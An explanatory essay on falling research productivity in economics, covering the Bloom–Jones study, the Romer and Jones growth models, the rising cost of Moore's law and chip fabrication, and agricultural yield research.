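# Declining research productivity and the rising cost of new ideas in science

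## What research productivity is and how it is measured

Research productivity is the amount of progress a field gets from a given amount of research. Economists calculate it by dividing the field's rate of progress, usually its yearly percentage growth, by the research effort that went into it. The ratio has fallen for decades in computer chips, farming, medicine and the American economy as a whole. Where progress has held steady, the reason is that people kept adding researchers and money. The decline matters to economists because most modern theories of growth trace rising living standards to new ideas. It also matters for forecasts about artificial intelligence, since machines that do research could supply some of the extra effort needed to maintain progress.

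The subject grew out of the puzzle of why US economic growth did not speed up as research expanded. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) puts the growth of US income per person at around 2 percent a year for the past 150 years, with little change in the rate. Research grew much faster. *Draft for comment*, an essay on this literature for the website Roots of Progress, quotes the count that the economist Charles Jones used in 1995: under 200,000 scientists and engineers worked in American research and development in 1950, and nearly 1 million did by 1987. If economic growth had risen in proportion, it would have reached something like 10 percent a year, and incomes would have doubled every seven years instead of every thirty-five.

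Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, restate the puzzle as an identity:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Research productivity is the growth rate of a field divided by its number of researchers. Because this is true by definition, it can be more or less useful but not wrong. Suppose a field improves by 2 percent a year with 100 researchers, so that each accounts for 0.02 of a percentage point of growth. Some decades later it still improves by 2 percent a year, but with 400 researchers, each accounting for 0.005 of a point. Research productivity has fallen to a quarter of its earlier level, although progress never slowed. Each step forward takes more research effort when productivity falls, but a growing budget can keep progress from slowing for a long time.

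The ratio alone does not show why research productivity has declined. Researchers may have made the easier discoveries first, or universities and companies may have become worse at organising research. Clancy's review for the OECD, *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, leaves both explanations open. A field may also hit a bottleneck, where a shortage of one input, such as experiments or computing power, limits progress even if the other inputs are plentiful.

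### Measuring progress

Ideas have no natural unit, so Bloom and colleagues define one idea as an advance that raises the level of a field by a constant percentage, on average. If that percentage is 1 percent, an idea adds one unit to a field at a level of 100 and two units to a field at 200. A steady flow of ideas then produces steady exponential growth.

Bloom and colleagues took the convention of counting proportional gains from growth theory, in which each step up a "quality ladder" multiplies quality by the same factor. Patent counts for most of the twentieth century fit this assumption reasonably well. It is still a convention, and Bloom and colleagues write that a more accurate title for their paper might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Critics who prefer to count absolute gains, such as extra bushels per acre, find a smaller decline in the same data.

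Some fields come with a gauge of their own, such as the number of transistors on a chip or the yield of a field of wheat. A whole economy has no such gauge, and economists usually fall back on total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. The idea goes back to Robert Solow, who in the 1950s worked out how to calculate its growth without observing technology at all:

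TFP growth = growth of output per worker − (capital's share of output × growth of capital per worker)

Suppose output per worker grows by 3 percent a year, capital per worker also grows by 3 percent, and capital's share of income is one third. Extra machines and buildings then explain 1 percentage point of the growth, and the other 2 are TFP growth. *Draft for comment* recounts that when Solow did this calculation for the United States from 1909 to 1949, capital explained only an eighth of the rise in output per worker. He attributed the remaining seven eighths to technical change in a broad sense.

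Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) is too broad to isolate the effect of new ideas. It is calculated as a remainder, so it includes everything that lets an economy produce more from the same inputs, such as better management and a better match of workers to jobs, as well as errors in the data. Clancy cites work by the economist Dietrich Vollrath that traces part of the American TFP slowdown since 2000 to consumers spending more on services and workers moving house less often, neither of which has much to do with invention. TFP is still the usual choice for a whole economy because it includes the effects of entirely new technologies, which a measure for one product would miss.

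### Measuring effort

A headcount of scientists leaves out equipment and materials, and it counts a brilliant researcher the same as a mediocre one. Total spending includes everything, but rising salaries alone push it up over the years. The usual compromise is to divide research spending by the wage of skilled workers. This gives the number of *effective researchers*, or how many people the money could hire if it all went on salaries.

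In Clancy's example, an industry spends $20 million on research in 1950, when a scientist earns $20,000 a year, and $80 million in 2000, when a scientist earns $80,000, all in inflation-adjusted dollars. Dividing spending by salary gives 1,000 effective researchers in both years. If half the budget goes to laboratories and materials, the industry employs only 500 scientists, but the effective number is still 1,000.

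Economists divide research spending by wages rather than by a price index, even though a richer society can buy more microscopes per scientist, because they want to test the hypothesis that a fixed population can keep up a fixed rate of growth. Imagine a country whose population never changes and which always spends 2 percent of its output on research. As the country gets richer, its research budget and wages grow at about the same rate, so the budget divided by the wage stays roughly constant. If that constant effort yields constant growth, this measure correctly shows constant research productivity. Dividing growth by the inflation-adjusted budget instead would show research productivity falling merely because the country had become richer.

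Another advantage of deflating by wages is that it allows for a shortage of talent. If a field expands by hiring less able people at lower pay, they add less to measured effort. For the wage, Bloom and colleagues use the average income of American men with at least four years of college. As more people went to college, the average graduate may have become less exceptional. If so, the pay of a graduate of constant ability rose faster than this series shows, and research effort grew less than the calculations suggest. They found similar results when they used GDP per person instead of the graduate wage.

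### The models of Romer and Jones

The main reason to expect constant research productivity is a model that Paul Romer published in 1990, which earned a Nobel Prize and shaped much of the later theory. Romer started from the fact that ideas are *nonrival*, meaning that any number of people can use a design at once, so each researcher can draw on everything others have worked out. In the model, the number of new designs per year is proportional to both the number of researchers (strictly, their total training) and the stock of existing designs. An engineer today with the same schooling as an engineer of a century ago gets more done because today's engineer can use what others have worked out since.

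In Romer's model, doubling the stock of designs doubles the number of new designs each researcher produces, so the percentage growth rate stays the same. A constant number of researchers can therefore sustain exponential growth forever. Romer called unbounded growth "more like an assumption than a result of the model". He thought evidence should settle whether research opportunities were petering out, and he saw none in recent history that they were.

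In 1995 Charles Jones published two papers on models in which research drives growth; their abstracts appear in *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*. One proposed that if a quantity permanently affects the growth rate, and growth shows no large lasting change, then the quantity should show none either, unless something else offsets it. American research effort had risen enormously but American growth had not, so models driven by research failed this test badly. The other paper repaired Romer's model by letting the productivity of research depend on how much people have already discovered. In that version, a constant number of researchers cannot sustain exponential growth.

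A single equation covers both models:

growth of A = α × A^(−β) × S^λ

- **A** is the level the field has reached: transistors per chip, bushels per acre, or TFP for a whole economy.
- **S** is research effort, in effective researchers.
- **α** is a constant that sets the scale.
- **β** measures diminishing returns. Each doubling of A divides research productivity by 2 to the power β.
- **λ** measures duplication. Multiplying effort by n, all at once, multiplies progress by n to the power λ.

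Romer's model is the case where β is 0 and λ is 1, so growth is α × S. In Jones's model, β is above 0. Each time the field's level doubles, research productivity halves if β is 1 and falls to an eighth of its previous value if β is 3.

Many papers write the equation for the number of new ideas instead of the percentage growth, with an exponent φ (phi) on A, where β = 1 − φ. Jones's handbook chapter *Growth and Ideas* describes two opposing effects of past discoveries. They help today's researchers, who build on them, but they also use up the easy finds, as in a pond stocked with only 100 fish, where each catch makes the next one harder. When β is between 0 and 1, the first effect is stronger, and each researcher adds more in absolute terms than a predecessor did, though not enough to keep the percentage growth from falling. When β is 1, a team of constant size adds the same absolute amount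 every year. When β is above 1, the second effect is stronger, and even the absolute gains shrink.

### What steady growth requires

For growth to stay constant, the right-hand side of the equation must stay constant too, so S^λ has to rise exactly as fast as A^β. The growth rate of a power is the exponent times the growth rate of the thing itself. That gives λ × (growth of S) = β × (growth of A), or

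growth of S = (β/λ) × growth of A

Research effort must grow at β/λ times the rate at which the field itself grows.

Suppose the invented field from earlier took about 35 years to go from 100 researchers to 400. Its level, A, grows by 2 percent a year, so it doubled in that time, while research productivity fell to a quarter. If λ is 1, this makes β equal to 2, and effort had to grow by 4 percent a year to keep A growing at 2 percent. Economists who assume that λ is 1 estimate β the same way, dividing the yearly rate at which research productivity falls by the yearly rate at which the field advances.

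A rapid fall in research productivity does not by itself show that a field is difficult. If one field improves by 20 percent a year with a β of 0.5 and another improves by 1 percent a year with a β of 4, then in steady growth research productivity falls by 10 percent a year in the first and 4 percent a year in the second. Progress is still far easier in the first field. Its research productivity falls faster only because the field improves so much faster, since each improvement of a given size reduces productivity less than it would in the second field.

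The two models also have different policy implications. In Romer's, a subsidy that permanently raises the number of researchers permanently raises the growth rate. In Jones's, the same subsidy raises growth temporarily and leaves the economy at a permanently higher level, but the growth rate then gradually returns to what the increase in research effort can support. If research effort stops growing, the percentage growth rate falls towards zero, though A keeps rising. The number of researchers cannot grow faster than the population forever, so long-run economic growth in Jones's model depends on population growth. A country can exceed that long-run rate for decades by educating more people and moving a larger share of them into research. According to *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (Jones, 2002), the United States has been doing this and is far from its long-run path.

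### Duplication

Ten teams racing for the same patent will not make ten times the progress of one team, because they duplicate each other's work. The exponent λ on research effort accounts for this duplication. At a λ of 0.75, doubling effort gives 1.68 times the progress (2 to the power 0.75), and ten times the effort gives 5.6 times. Progress per researcher falls in both cases, even if ideas have not become harder to find.

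Duplication can therefore explain part of a decline in research productivity. In the invented field, effort quadrupled. With λ at 0.75, four times the researchers produce only 2.8 times as much at any given moment, which alone would cut progress per researcher to 71 percent of its old value. The rest of the fall to 25 percent comes from ideas getting harder to find, and the implied β is 1.5 instead of 2. The ratio β/λ is 2 either way. Steady growth in a field determines only this ratio, not the two parameters separately. The ratio is enough to project the past trend forward, but not to predict what would happen if effort jumped a hundredfold overnight, because the immediate gain depends on λ alone.

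Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1 in their main results for several reasons. Weighting research effort by wages already accounts for a fall in researchers' average talent. A lower λ would shrink the measured decline without reversing it, and even halving the growth of research effort, which they consider extreme, would not change their conclusion. Crowding is probably worse when effort doubles within a year than when it doubles over decades. Economists also disagree on the right value, and Michael Kremer has even considered a λ above 1, on the grounds that researchers help one another. Bloom and colleagues also rerun their main results with λ at three quarters.

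### The study by Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb

Jones's 1995 evidence came from whole economies, and other theorists soon proposed another explanation for it. Suppose an economy has 10 products and 1,000 researchers, with 100 working on each product, and every product improves by 2 percent a year. The economy then doubles to 20 products and 2,000 researchers, but each product still has 100 researchers and still improves by 2 percent a year. Measured research productivity for the whole economy has halved, although it hasn't changed for any product. If the world works like this, national figures can't show whether ideas are getting harder to find, and Romer's assumption could still hold for individual products.

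Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb tested whether research productivity had stayed constant in individual fields, choosing ones with good records of both progress and research effort.

| Case | Measure of progress | Measure of effort |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | Growth in transistors per chip | Research spending of chip firms and equipment makers, divided by the skilled wage |
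| Corn, soybeans, cotton, wheat | Growth in crop yields | Spending on research to raise or protect yields, divided by the skilled wage |
| Cancer and heart disease | Years of life saved per 100,000 people | Number of scientific publications, or of publications on clinical trials |
| Listed US firms | Growth by decade in sales, market value, employment or sales per worker | The firm's own research spending, divided by the skilled wage |
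| The US economy | TFP growth by decade | National investment in research, software and creative works, divided by the skilled wage |

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" also tracks the number of new drugs. It includes data on firms because a handful of case studies may not be typical. It also includes an economy-wide calculation because research productivity could fall within every existing technology but hold steady overall if new technologies keep replacing old ones. The disease figures count years of life rather than percentage growth, so they can't be used to estimate β.

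Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found that research productivity fell in nearly every case they examined. The paper first circulated in 2017 and went through several revisions before journal publication. According to Jones's record of the changes, the team added measures of total factor productivity for chips and agriculture, and then more firm data from the US Census of Manufactures. The published version kept the original conclusion. Clancy reviewed the debate that followed and found considerable agreement about what the data show, but much less about whether percentage growth is the right standard.

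Some errors in such data make a decline in research productivity harder to find, but the more serious ones can create a false decline. If an advance in materials science spills over into chips, the chip industry gets progress it did not pay for, and its research productivity looks too high. If early records missed some research spending, effort seems to have grown faster than it did, and productivity can appear to fall when it did not. Bloom and colleagues tried to limit this second problem by including firms that are no longer prominent, but they acknowledge that the risk remains.

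## Computer chips and the cost of Moore's law

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip, the tiny switches it computes with, doubles about every two years. That is growth of about 41 percent a year, or 35 percent if compounded continuously. The industry kept close to that pace for decades, and its records of both progress and research spending are unusually good, so chips give one of the clearest measurements of falling research productivity.

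Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, made the original forecast in 1965, when a trade magazine asked him to predict the industry's next ten years. He had few data points, as he recalled in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (Moore, 1995). They were a single transistor from 1959, a few early circuits, and a 1965 circuit with 50 or 60 components. These fitted a doubling of components every year, so he extended the line to about 64,000 components in 1975. The industry roughly met that forecast. In 1975 Moore concluded that the progress had come from larger chips, finer features and "cleverness", by which he mostly meant removing wasted space. The newest memory chips had no wasted space left, so he slowed the forecast to a doubling every two years.

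The forecast was also about the price of transistors. Chipmakers print many chips at once on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer, and *Moore's Law at 40* (Moore, 2006) compares the business to selling land. The price of finished silicon had stayed near $1 billion an acre for as long as Moore had worked in the industry, so doubling the number of transistors on the same area halved the price of each one.

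### The 18-fold rise in research effort

Bloom and colleagues treated the 35 percent growth rate as constant and calculated how much research it required. They added up the research spending of 30 chip firms and 11 makers of chipmaking equipment from around the world, then converted the total into effective researchers. Between 1971 and 2014, this measure of effort rose 18-fold. Since growth stayed the same, research productivity fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8 percent a year, halving about every ten years.

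It is hard to decide which research to count, because IBM and Toshiba made many things besides chips, and Intel did a lot of research that had little to do with fitting more transistors on a chip. Bloom and colleagues used patents to estimate the relevant share. Their narrow measure weights each firm's research budget by the share of its patents in the semiconductor class. Intel's share was 75 percent in 1970 and 8 percent by 2010, so this measure leaves out most of Intel's later research. Their broad measure counts all research spending by specialised chip firms and scales down only the conglomerates' spending. Some variants also halve the weight of conglomerates and of newer firms that make memory chips or chips for televisions and cars.

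| Research counted | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Yearly fall in research productivity | Implied β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 8-fold | 4.8% | 0.14 |
| Narrow, conglomerates halved | 11-fold | 5.6% | 0.16 |
| Main estimate | 18-fold | 6.8% | 0.19 |
| Broad, conglomerates halved | 26-fold | 7.6% | 0.22 |
| Intel only (narrow) | 347-fold | 13.6% | 0.39 |
| Intel and AMD (narrow) | 352-fold | 13.6% | 0.39 |

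Halving the weight of the conglomerates raises the narrow estimate from 8 to 11 because those firms did a larger share of the research in 1971 than in 2014. The industry-wide range of 8 to 26 is a better guide to the difficulty of making chips than Intel's 347-fold rise, which mostly reflects the company's own growth. Intel was three years old in 1971 and accounted for 0.4 percent of the industry's research spending.

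### Why diminishing returns are mild

Dividing the yearly fall in research productivity by the yearly growth in transistor counts gives β for chips:

β = 6.8 / 35 ≈ 0.2

This is the smallest β that Bloom and colleagues found in any case where research productivity fell. For the US economy as a whole they put it above 3, and with a β of 3 a single doubling would need eight times the effort. Research productivity still fell faster in chips than in the economy, because chips went through so many doublings. Between 1971 and 2014 the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, a rise of roughly 3 million-fold. Each doubling needed only about 14 percent more researchers than the last, but together these increases multiplied the number of researchers by 18.

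Chipmakers paid for the extra researchers because customers wanted better chips for almost everything. Moore notes that the industry's revenue grew a hundredfold, before adjusting for inflation, between 1968 and 2004. Soft Machines, a blog on science and innovation policy, calls the situation unsustainable and argues that it must explain much of the recent slowdown in the growth of computing power. That may be right, but a β of 0.2 isn't enough to show it. It implies that research effort must double every decade, which a fast-growing industry can afford for a long time, until its revenue stops keeping up.

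Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short commentary on the study, also objects to calling any of this "harder". It argues that needing 25 times the researchers should be no surprise, because after 25 doublings the next one adds over 30 million times as many transistors as the first did. In absolute terms the objection is correct. On the 18-fold estimate, the average researcher in 2014 added around 165,000 times as many transistors per chip each year as a researcher in 1971. But the percentage gain per researcher fell, and the falling price of computing depended on percentage gains.

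### Does the estimate hold up?

Gaps in the early records, or help from other fields that has since declined, could make research productivity appear to fall when it had not, but either would have to be very large to change the conclusion. Research effort would have stayed constant only if the records omitted 17 dollars of research for every dollar they counted in 1971, and omitted nothing in 2014. If they omitted half of the research done in 1971, effort would still have risen 9-fold.

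The choice of wage series matters little. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, tried a skilled wage that grew 1 percentage point a year faster, and then GDP per person. The yearly fall in research productivity shrank to 5.8 percent with the first and 5.6 percent with the second, and β still rounded to 0.2. When they measured progress by total factor productivity in chip manufacturing instead of transistor counts, β was 0.3 with both alternatives. Setting λ to three quarters to allow for duplicated research reduces the fall to 5.1 percent a year.

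The blog Nintil reexamined the same data to test whether Intel had simply become bad at research. Intel's research budget rose 6.7-fold between 1996 and 2015 while that of its rival AMD rose 2.4-fold, and AMD's processors then improved much faster than Intel's. But AMD has its chips made by TSMC, a Taiwanese company that manufactures chips other firms design. Nintil therefore counted only TSMC and the equipment makers, whose work shrinks transistors. Their research effort still rose about 8-fold between 1995 and 2015.

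This measure rose 8-fold in 20 years, while the narrow measure took 43, though Nintil treats the two as matching. Growth of more than 10 percent a year would put β at about 0.3. Part of the difference is probably the start-up effect again, since TSMC was a young company in 1995. Still, it's hard to find any group of firms whose effort stayed flat.

### Factories and lithography machines

These figures exclude the cost of building chip factories, which is not research spending because factories apply existing ideas rather than produce new ones. That cost still affects the pace of progress, because a new generation of chips is worth developing only if someone can afford to make it.

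The most expensive machines in a chip factory are for lithography, which uses light to print the circuit onto the wafer one layer at a time. Moore recalled that when Intel set up its first factory in 1968, any piece of equipment cost about $12,000. By 1995 he expected production tools to reach $12 million within a couple of years, though they handled no more wafers per hour than the old ones. This thousandfold increase was affordable because each wafer had 16 times the area and its features had shrunk from about 10 microns to 0.25, so about 1,600 times as many fit in the same space. The machine's cost per printed feature had fallen by a factor of about 25, before allowing for the extra layers in newer chips.

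The newest machines use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. ASML's *Financial performance*, part of its 2025 annual report, records sales of 48 EUV machines that year. chippub, an industry newsletter, puts the revenue from them at €11.6 billion, or about €240 million per machine. Some of the recent price rise reflects higher speed. According to Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*, ASML's finance chief told investors that the current standard model prints 220 wafers an hour, up from 160 for its predecessor, and is priced accordingly.

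The rest of the money buys finer printing. ASML's latest type of machine, High NA, has optics that collect light from a wider angle and so form a sharper image. *ASML ships first high-NA EUV production scanner* (Van Gerven, 2025) reported the first delivery of the mass-production version, the EXE:5200B, in July 2025. It costs about $380 million, weighs 150 tonnes and takes 250 engineers six months to assemble, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. It can print features as small as 8 nanometres, down from 13, which allows about 2.9 times as many transistors in one exposure.

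Whether a High NA machine is worth $380 million depends on how many standard EUV exposures it replaces. Manufacturers can print features too fine for a standard EUV machine by exposing the same layer several times with different patterns. Going by prices and advertised speeds, a High NA exposure costs perhaps twice as much as a standard one, so it pays only where it replaces at least two standard ones. ASML announced in July 2026 that Intel was shipping processors with some layers printed on High NA machines (*High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product*, 2026). Intel can also print those layers on the older machines with equally good yields. DIGITIMES reports that TSMC has decided not to use High NA for its latest generations because of the cost.

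The price of a lithography machine doubled about every three years from 1968 to the late 1990s, and about every five and a half years from then until 2025.

Growth in factory costs has also slowed. Under Rock's law, a rule of thumb named after the Intel investor Arthur Rock, the cost of a factory doubles every four years. A new factory cost around $200 million in 1980 and $1 billion by the early 1990s, according to The Fab, an online history of the industry. Moore put the cost of those under construction in 1995 at over $2 billion. The consultancy IBS estimates that a factory for the newest generation of chips, called 2nm, costs $28 billion, which is $8 billion more than one for the previous generation, 3nm (Morphy, *A 2nm-capable wafer fab will come with a $28 billion tag*). These names are now only labels, and no part of a 2nm chip is 2 nanometres wide. Since 1980, the cost of a new factory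 has doubled about every six years. If it had doubled every four years, as Rock's law predicts, a new factory would now cost nearly $500 billion.

Much of the increase also comes from larger factories. Moore's 1995 figure was for a factory processing about 5,000 wafers a week, each 200 millimetres across. The IBS figure is for one processing 50,000 a month, each 300 millimetres across, or about five times the area of silicon in a given time. Over those three decades, the cost of a factory rose 14-fold, but the cost per unit of silicon area rose less than threefold, while US consumer prices roughly doubled.

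Higher estimates are harder to interpret. In a discussion of Elon Musk's planned plant in Texas, LaPedus argues in *Foundryecosystem Report* that $55 billion or more is now a better estimate for a leading-edge factory than the usual $20 billion. Location may explain part of the difference, since TrendForce's *TSMC's $265B U.S. Bet* (2026) puts construction costs in the United States at four to five times the usual level.

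### Progress since 2014

Bloom and colleagues' series on research effort ends in 2014, and Nintil's ends in 2015. ASML's research spending rose 9 percent in 2025, to €4.7 billion, but one company's spending in one year gives only a small hint of the trend since those series ended.

The evidence on progress is better, but what it shows depends heavily on the measure. The Fab's *Two slopes, running in opposite economic directions* charts transistor counts from 2,300 on an Intel chip in 1971 to roughly 134 billion on a recent one, which is still about one doubling every two years. But manufacturers now reach the highest counts partly by joining several pieces of silicon in one package, which does not make each transistor smaller.

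Transistor density, the number of transistors in a given area, is growing much more slowly than it used to. Live in the Future (2026), a little-known site that has compiled a cost curve for successive chip generations, reports a density gain of 15 to 23 percent from 3nm to 2nm. TSMC's 3nm and 2nm chips reached volume production roughly three years apart, and at the old pace density would have nearly tripled in that time. Growth of 5 to 7 percent a year, instead of 35, would mean that research productivity has dropped to a fifth or less of its 2014 level, even if research effort hasn't grown at all. I would not estimate a new β from a single step between generations, but this one suggests that the constant 35 percent in the main estimate is too high for recent years.

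The price of a transistor has stopped falling, at least in the most advanced chips. Live in the Future puts a 2nm wafer at about $30,000, which is 50 percent more than a 3nm wafer. The 2nm wafer holds only 15 to 23 percent more transistors, so each one costs 22 to 30 percent more. A wafer's price includes TSMC's profit, though, and TSMC can charge more when demand from AI companies exceeds what it can make.

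Creative Strategies' *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* avoids that problem by modelling manufacturing cost instead. In its model, the cost of a billion transistors on a large AI chip had levelled off at about $5.40 by TSMC's 5nm generation and has risen since. Live in the Future dates the reversal much earlier, to the 28nm generation of the early 2010s. In both accounts, transistors have stopped getting cheaper. Moore's land prices explain why. When an acre of silicon costs more with each generation, transistors get cheaper only if density rises faster than that cost.

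### Researchers, equipment and the firms that remain

Bloom and colleagues calculated the number of effective researchers from total research budgets, so the 18-fold estimate doesn't separate extra spending on people from extra spending on equipment.

Spending on production equipment is far larger than any one firm's research budget. Silicon Wire's *TSMC's $56 Billion Year* (2026) puts TSMC's capital spending at $40.9 billion in 2025 and its planned spending for 2026 at $52 billion to $56 billion. Most of that growth is a response to demand. Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* (2026) reports that TSMC plans to expand capacity for its newest chip generations by 70 percent a year through 2028. The budget would therefore be rising steeply even if each factory cost the same as the last.

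Part of what chipmakers spend on equipment pays indirectly for research. ASML, which makes lithography machines, spent 14 percent of its 2025 revenue on research, or about €35 million for every €240 million of sales. Its suppliers also do research, which ASML pays for in the price of their parts. The price of a lithography machine therefore cannot be cleanly divided between research and materials.

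Few companies can still afford to make the most advanced chips. When Moore was preparing his first forecast, a conference panel on the industry's future included executives from six chipmakers, among them General Electric, Westinghouse and Zenith. In *Clash of the Foundries*, Patel and Koch (2024) count three established manufacturers competing at the 2nm generation, TSMC, Samsung and Intel, along with the Japanese newcomer Rapidus. At that point TSMC was making all the notable leading-edge processors, including Intel's. Intel has since begun to bring production back in-house, but Borecraft estimates that Intel's most advanced line can produce at most around 40,000 wafers a month, compared with about 90,000 for TSMC's 2nm factories by the end of 2026.

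## Crop yields and the research needed to keep them growing

An acre of American corn, soybeans, cotton or wheat yields about twice as much as it did in 1960. Bloom and colleagues put average yield growth across the four crops at around 1.5 percent a year, far below the 35 percent in chips. Even this slow growth took rapidly increasing research. Between 1969 and 2009, effective research on better seeds rose 6-fold for wheat, 11-fold for cotton and 23-fold for corn and soybeans.

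Bloom and colleagues measured progress by the average yield per acre planted on US farms. Because a drought or pest outbreak cuts a harvest much more than good weather raises it, they smoothed the yield series and took average growth over the following five years. Their measure of research effort covers public and private research in the United States, except research on machinery, farm management and the handling of crops after harvest.

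The narrow count of the remaining research covers only cross-breeding and genetic modification of seeds. The broad count adds research on crop protection, including herbicides and pesticides.

| Crop | Effort, seeds only | Research productivity, seeds only | Effort, with crop protection | Research productivity, with crop protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corn | up 23-fold | down 52-fold | up 5.3-fold | down 12-fold |
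| Soybeans | up 23-fold | down 19-fold | up 7.3-fold | down 5.8-fold |
| Cotton | up 11-fold | down 3.8-fold | up 1.7-fold | up 1.7-fold |
| Wheat | up 6.1-fold | down 12-fold | up 2-fold | down 3.8-fold |

Both counts use the same yields, so they differ only in research effort. Seed research grew quickly because it started small. Corn seed research was at most 23 percent of the broad total for corn in 1969. If its share had been larger, its 23-fold growth alone would have raised that total by more than the actual factor of 5.3.

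The narrow count also rises when a company moves scientists from insecticides to insect-resistant seeds, even if its total research effort is unchanged. Breeding insect resistance into a plant counts as seed research, while developing an insecticide to do the same job counts as crop protection. The broad count avoids this problem and is probably the better guide.

Judging from the table, the steady 1.5 percent is also an average that combines crops whose yield growth rose with crops whose yield growth fell. Growth more than halved for corn and nearly halved for wheat. It rose by about a quarter for soybeans and nearly tripled for cotton, which is why research productivity in cotton rises on the broad count.

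Research productivity fell by an average of 3.2 percent a year across the four crops on the broad count and 6.7 percent on the narrow one. Dividing these rates by yield growth of 1.5 percent gives a β of about 2 on the broad count and 4.5 on the narrow one, compared with 0.2 for chips.

### Research that keeps yields from falling

A wheat variety that resists a fungus today may lose its protection as the fungus evolves, and breeders then need a new variety just to restore the old yield. Economists call this work maintenance research. It does not show up in yield growth because it prevents losses rather than raising yields.

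As American wheat growing moved north and west before 1940, and pests and diseases evolved, farmers needed a continuing supply of new varieties just to keep yields level. *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?* (Alston and Pardey, 2022) takes this example from the economic historians Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode.

Yield growth therefore understates what research achieves. Suppose yields would fall by 1 percent a year without maintenance research, and that growth slows from 2 percent to 1 percent a year while research effort rises 5-fold. Research then adds 3 percent a year at the start and 2 percent at the end, so its productivity falls 7.5-fold. Measuring by yield growth alone would put the fall at 10-fold.

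Sparger, Norton and colleagues (2013), in *Is the share of agricultural maintenance research rising in the United States?*, estimated that maintenance makes up about 40 percent of US agricultural research, up from about a third 25 years earlier. The share left for improvement fell by about a tenth, from about 67 percent to 60. Their estimate covers all of agriculture and only part of the period since 1969, but a shift this small explains very little of a 12-fold decline in research productivity.

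Alston and Pardey, two agricultural economists, accept that research effort has grown much faster than farm productivity, but deny that this shows researchers becoming less productive. The calculation by Bloom and colleagues assumes that research raises productivity almost immediately and permanently. Agricultural economists usually assume that research takes years to reach farms, has its greatest effect much later, and then fades as varieties wear out or better ones replace them. Their two most common models spread the effect over 35 and 50 years.

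If knowledge wears out, growth can stop even when researchers are as productive as ever. If breeders release 10 good varieties a year and each lasts 20 years, the number of useful varieties climbs to 200 and stays there, because each new one then replaces one that has worn out. If yields depend on the number of useful varieties, they stop rising too.

This worsens the outlook for a fixed research budget. In Jones's model, a constant number of researchers keeps raising yields, though by a shrinking percentage, while in the models Alston and Pardey prefer, the same researchers eventually stop raising yields at all. Both approaches imply that steady growth requires an ever-larger research effort.

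Alston and Pardey also measured the output of wheat breeders by counting new varieties. American farmers adopted about 20 to 30 new wheat varieties a year between 1985 and 2004, and about 70 a year by the mid-2010s. The number of new varieties per dollar of accumulated research, after allowing for lags and depreciation, fell until the early 1990s, levelled off, and has risen since about 2000. But wheat yields kept growing by about the same amount each year, so their percentage growth slowed. Breeders are producing more varieties for each percentage point of yield growth, either because each new variety is a smaller improvement or because more of them only replace older ones that have worn out.

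The figures on effort are a bigger problem for the wheat result. Alston and Pardey found that the number of wheat-breeding scientists has stayed around 200 since 1970, and that inflation-adjusted spending rose from under $100 million a year to about $135 million. Bloom and colleagues estimate that effort on wheat seeds rose 6-fold, but they had to combine several older studies to work out how private spending was divided between crops. If effort was flat, research productivity in wheat roughly halved, as yield growth did, instead of falling 12-fold.

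### Farm yields and seed trials

Farm yields also depend on what farmers choose to plant. The magazine Asterisk, which attributes slow growth in the wider economy more to markets than to research, gives a hypothetical example in which researchers keep developing better seeds but farmers don't buy them. Yields would then stagnate even though the research was going well.

Delays in adopting new seed could explain the decline only if they were getting longer, since a constant delay only postpones the gains. Farmers seem to be adopting new seed faster. Alston and Pardey report that the average age of the wheat varieties in American fields, weighted by area, fell from 16 years in 1960 to 9.3 years in 2019. *Climate and agronomy, not genetics, underpin recent maize yield gains* (Rizzo, Monzon and colleagues, 2022) reports that farmers in irrigated parts of Nebraska replace their corn hybrids about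 every three years.

Seed trials avoid the question of adoption. Researchers grow old and new varieties side by side under the same conditions, so any difference in yield comes from the seed. *Simultaneous gains in grain yield and nitrogen efficiency over 70 years* compared seven American corn hybrids released between 1946 and 2015. Yield rose steadily by 0.10 tonnes per hectare (about 1.6 bushels an acre) for each year of release, and by 89 percent in total. Because the annual gain stayed the same while yields grew, it fell from about 1.3 percent of yield at the start to 0.7 percent by the end.

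So the improvement of corn seed itself slowed in percentage terms. Research productivity also fell when measured in bushels, because the absolute gain per year stayed the same while research effort rose at least 5-fold after 1969. That puts β for corn above 1 even in trials.

Soybean yields have grown at similar rates in trials and on farms. *Climate, Rotation, and Tillage Impacts on Soybean Yield Gains* cites trials in which 80 years of breeding added 23 kilograms per hectare a year, while national yields rose by 26 kilograms per hectare a year over a century. The paper's own 50-year field experiment is an exception to the general slowdown. Its yields fell slightly between 1975 and 1994 but have since risen by 40 to 52 kilograms per hectare a year. The change coincided with the arrival of soybeans engineered to tolerate the herbicide glyphosate and with better farming methods.

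Estimates of how much breeding has raised corn yields can differ widely between trials and farms. *Physiological adaptive traits are a potential allele reservoir for maize genetic progress* found that the gain from better genetics in European trials equalled 75 percent of the yield increase on farms. Rizzo and colleagues got a much lower figure for Nebraska, using yields from about 3,000 irrigated fields a year between 2005 and 2018 and a crop model to remove the effect of weather. Favourable weather accounted for 48 percent of the increase. Changes in farming, mainly more nitrogen fertiliser and denser planting, accounted for 39 percent, and better hybrids for 13 percent. The hybrids raised yields by 0.17 percent a year, compared with 0.60 to 0.83 percent in earlier trials.

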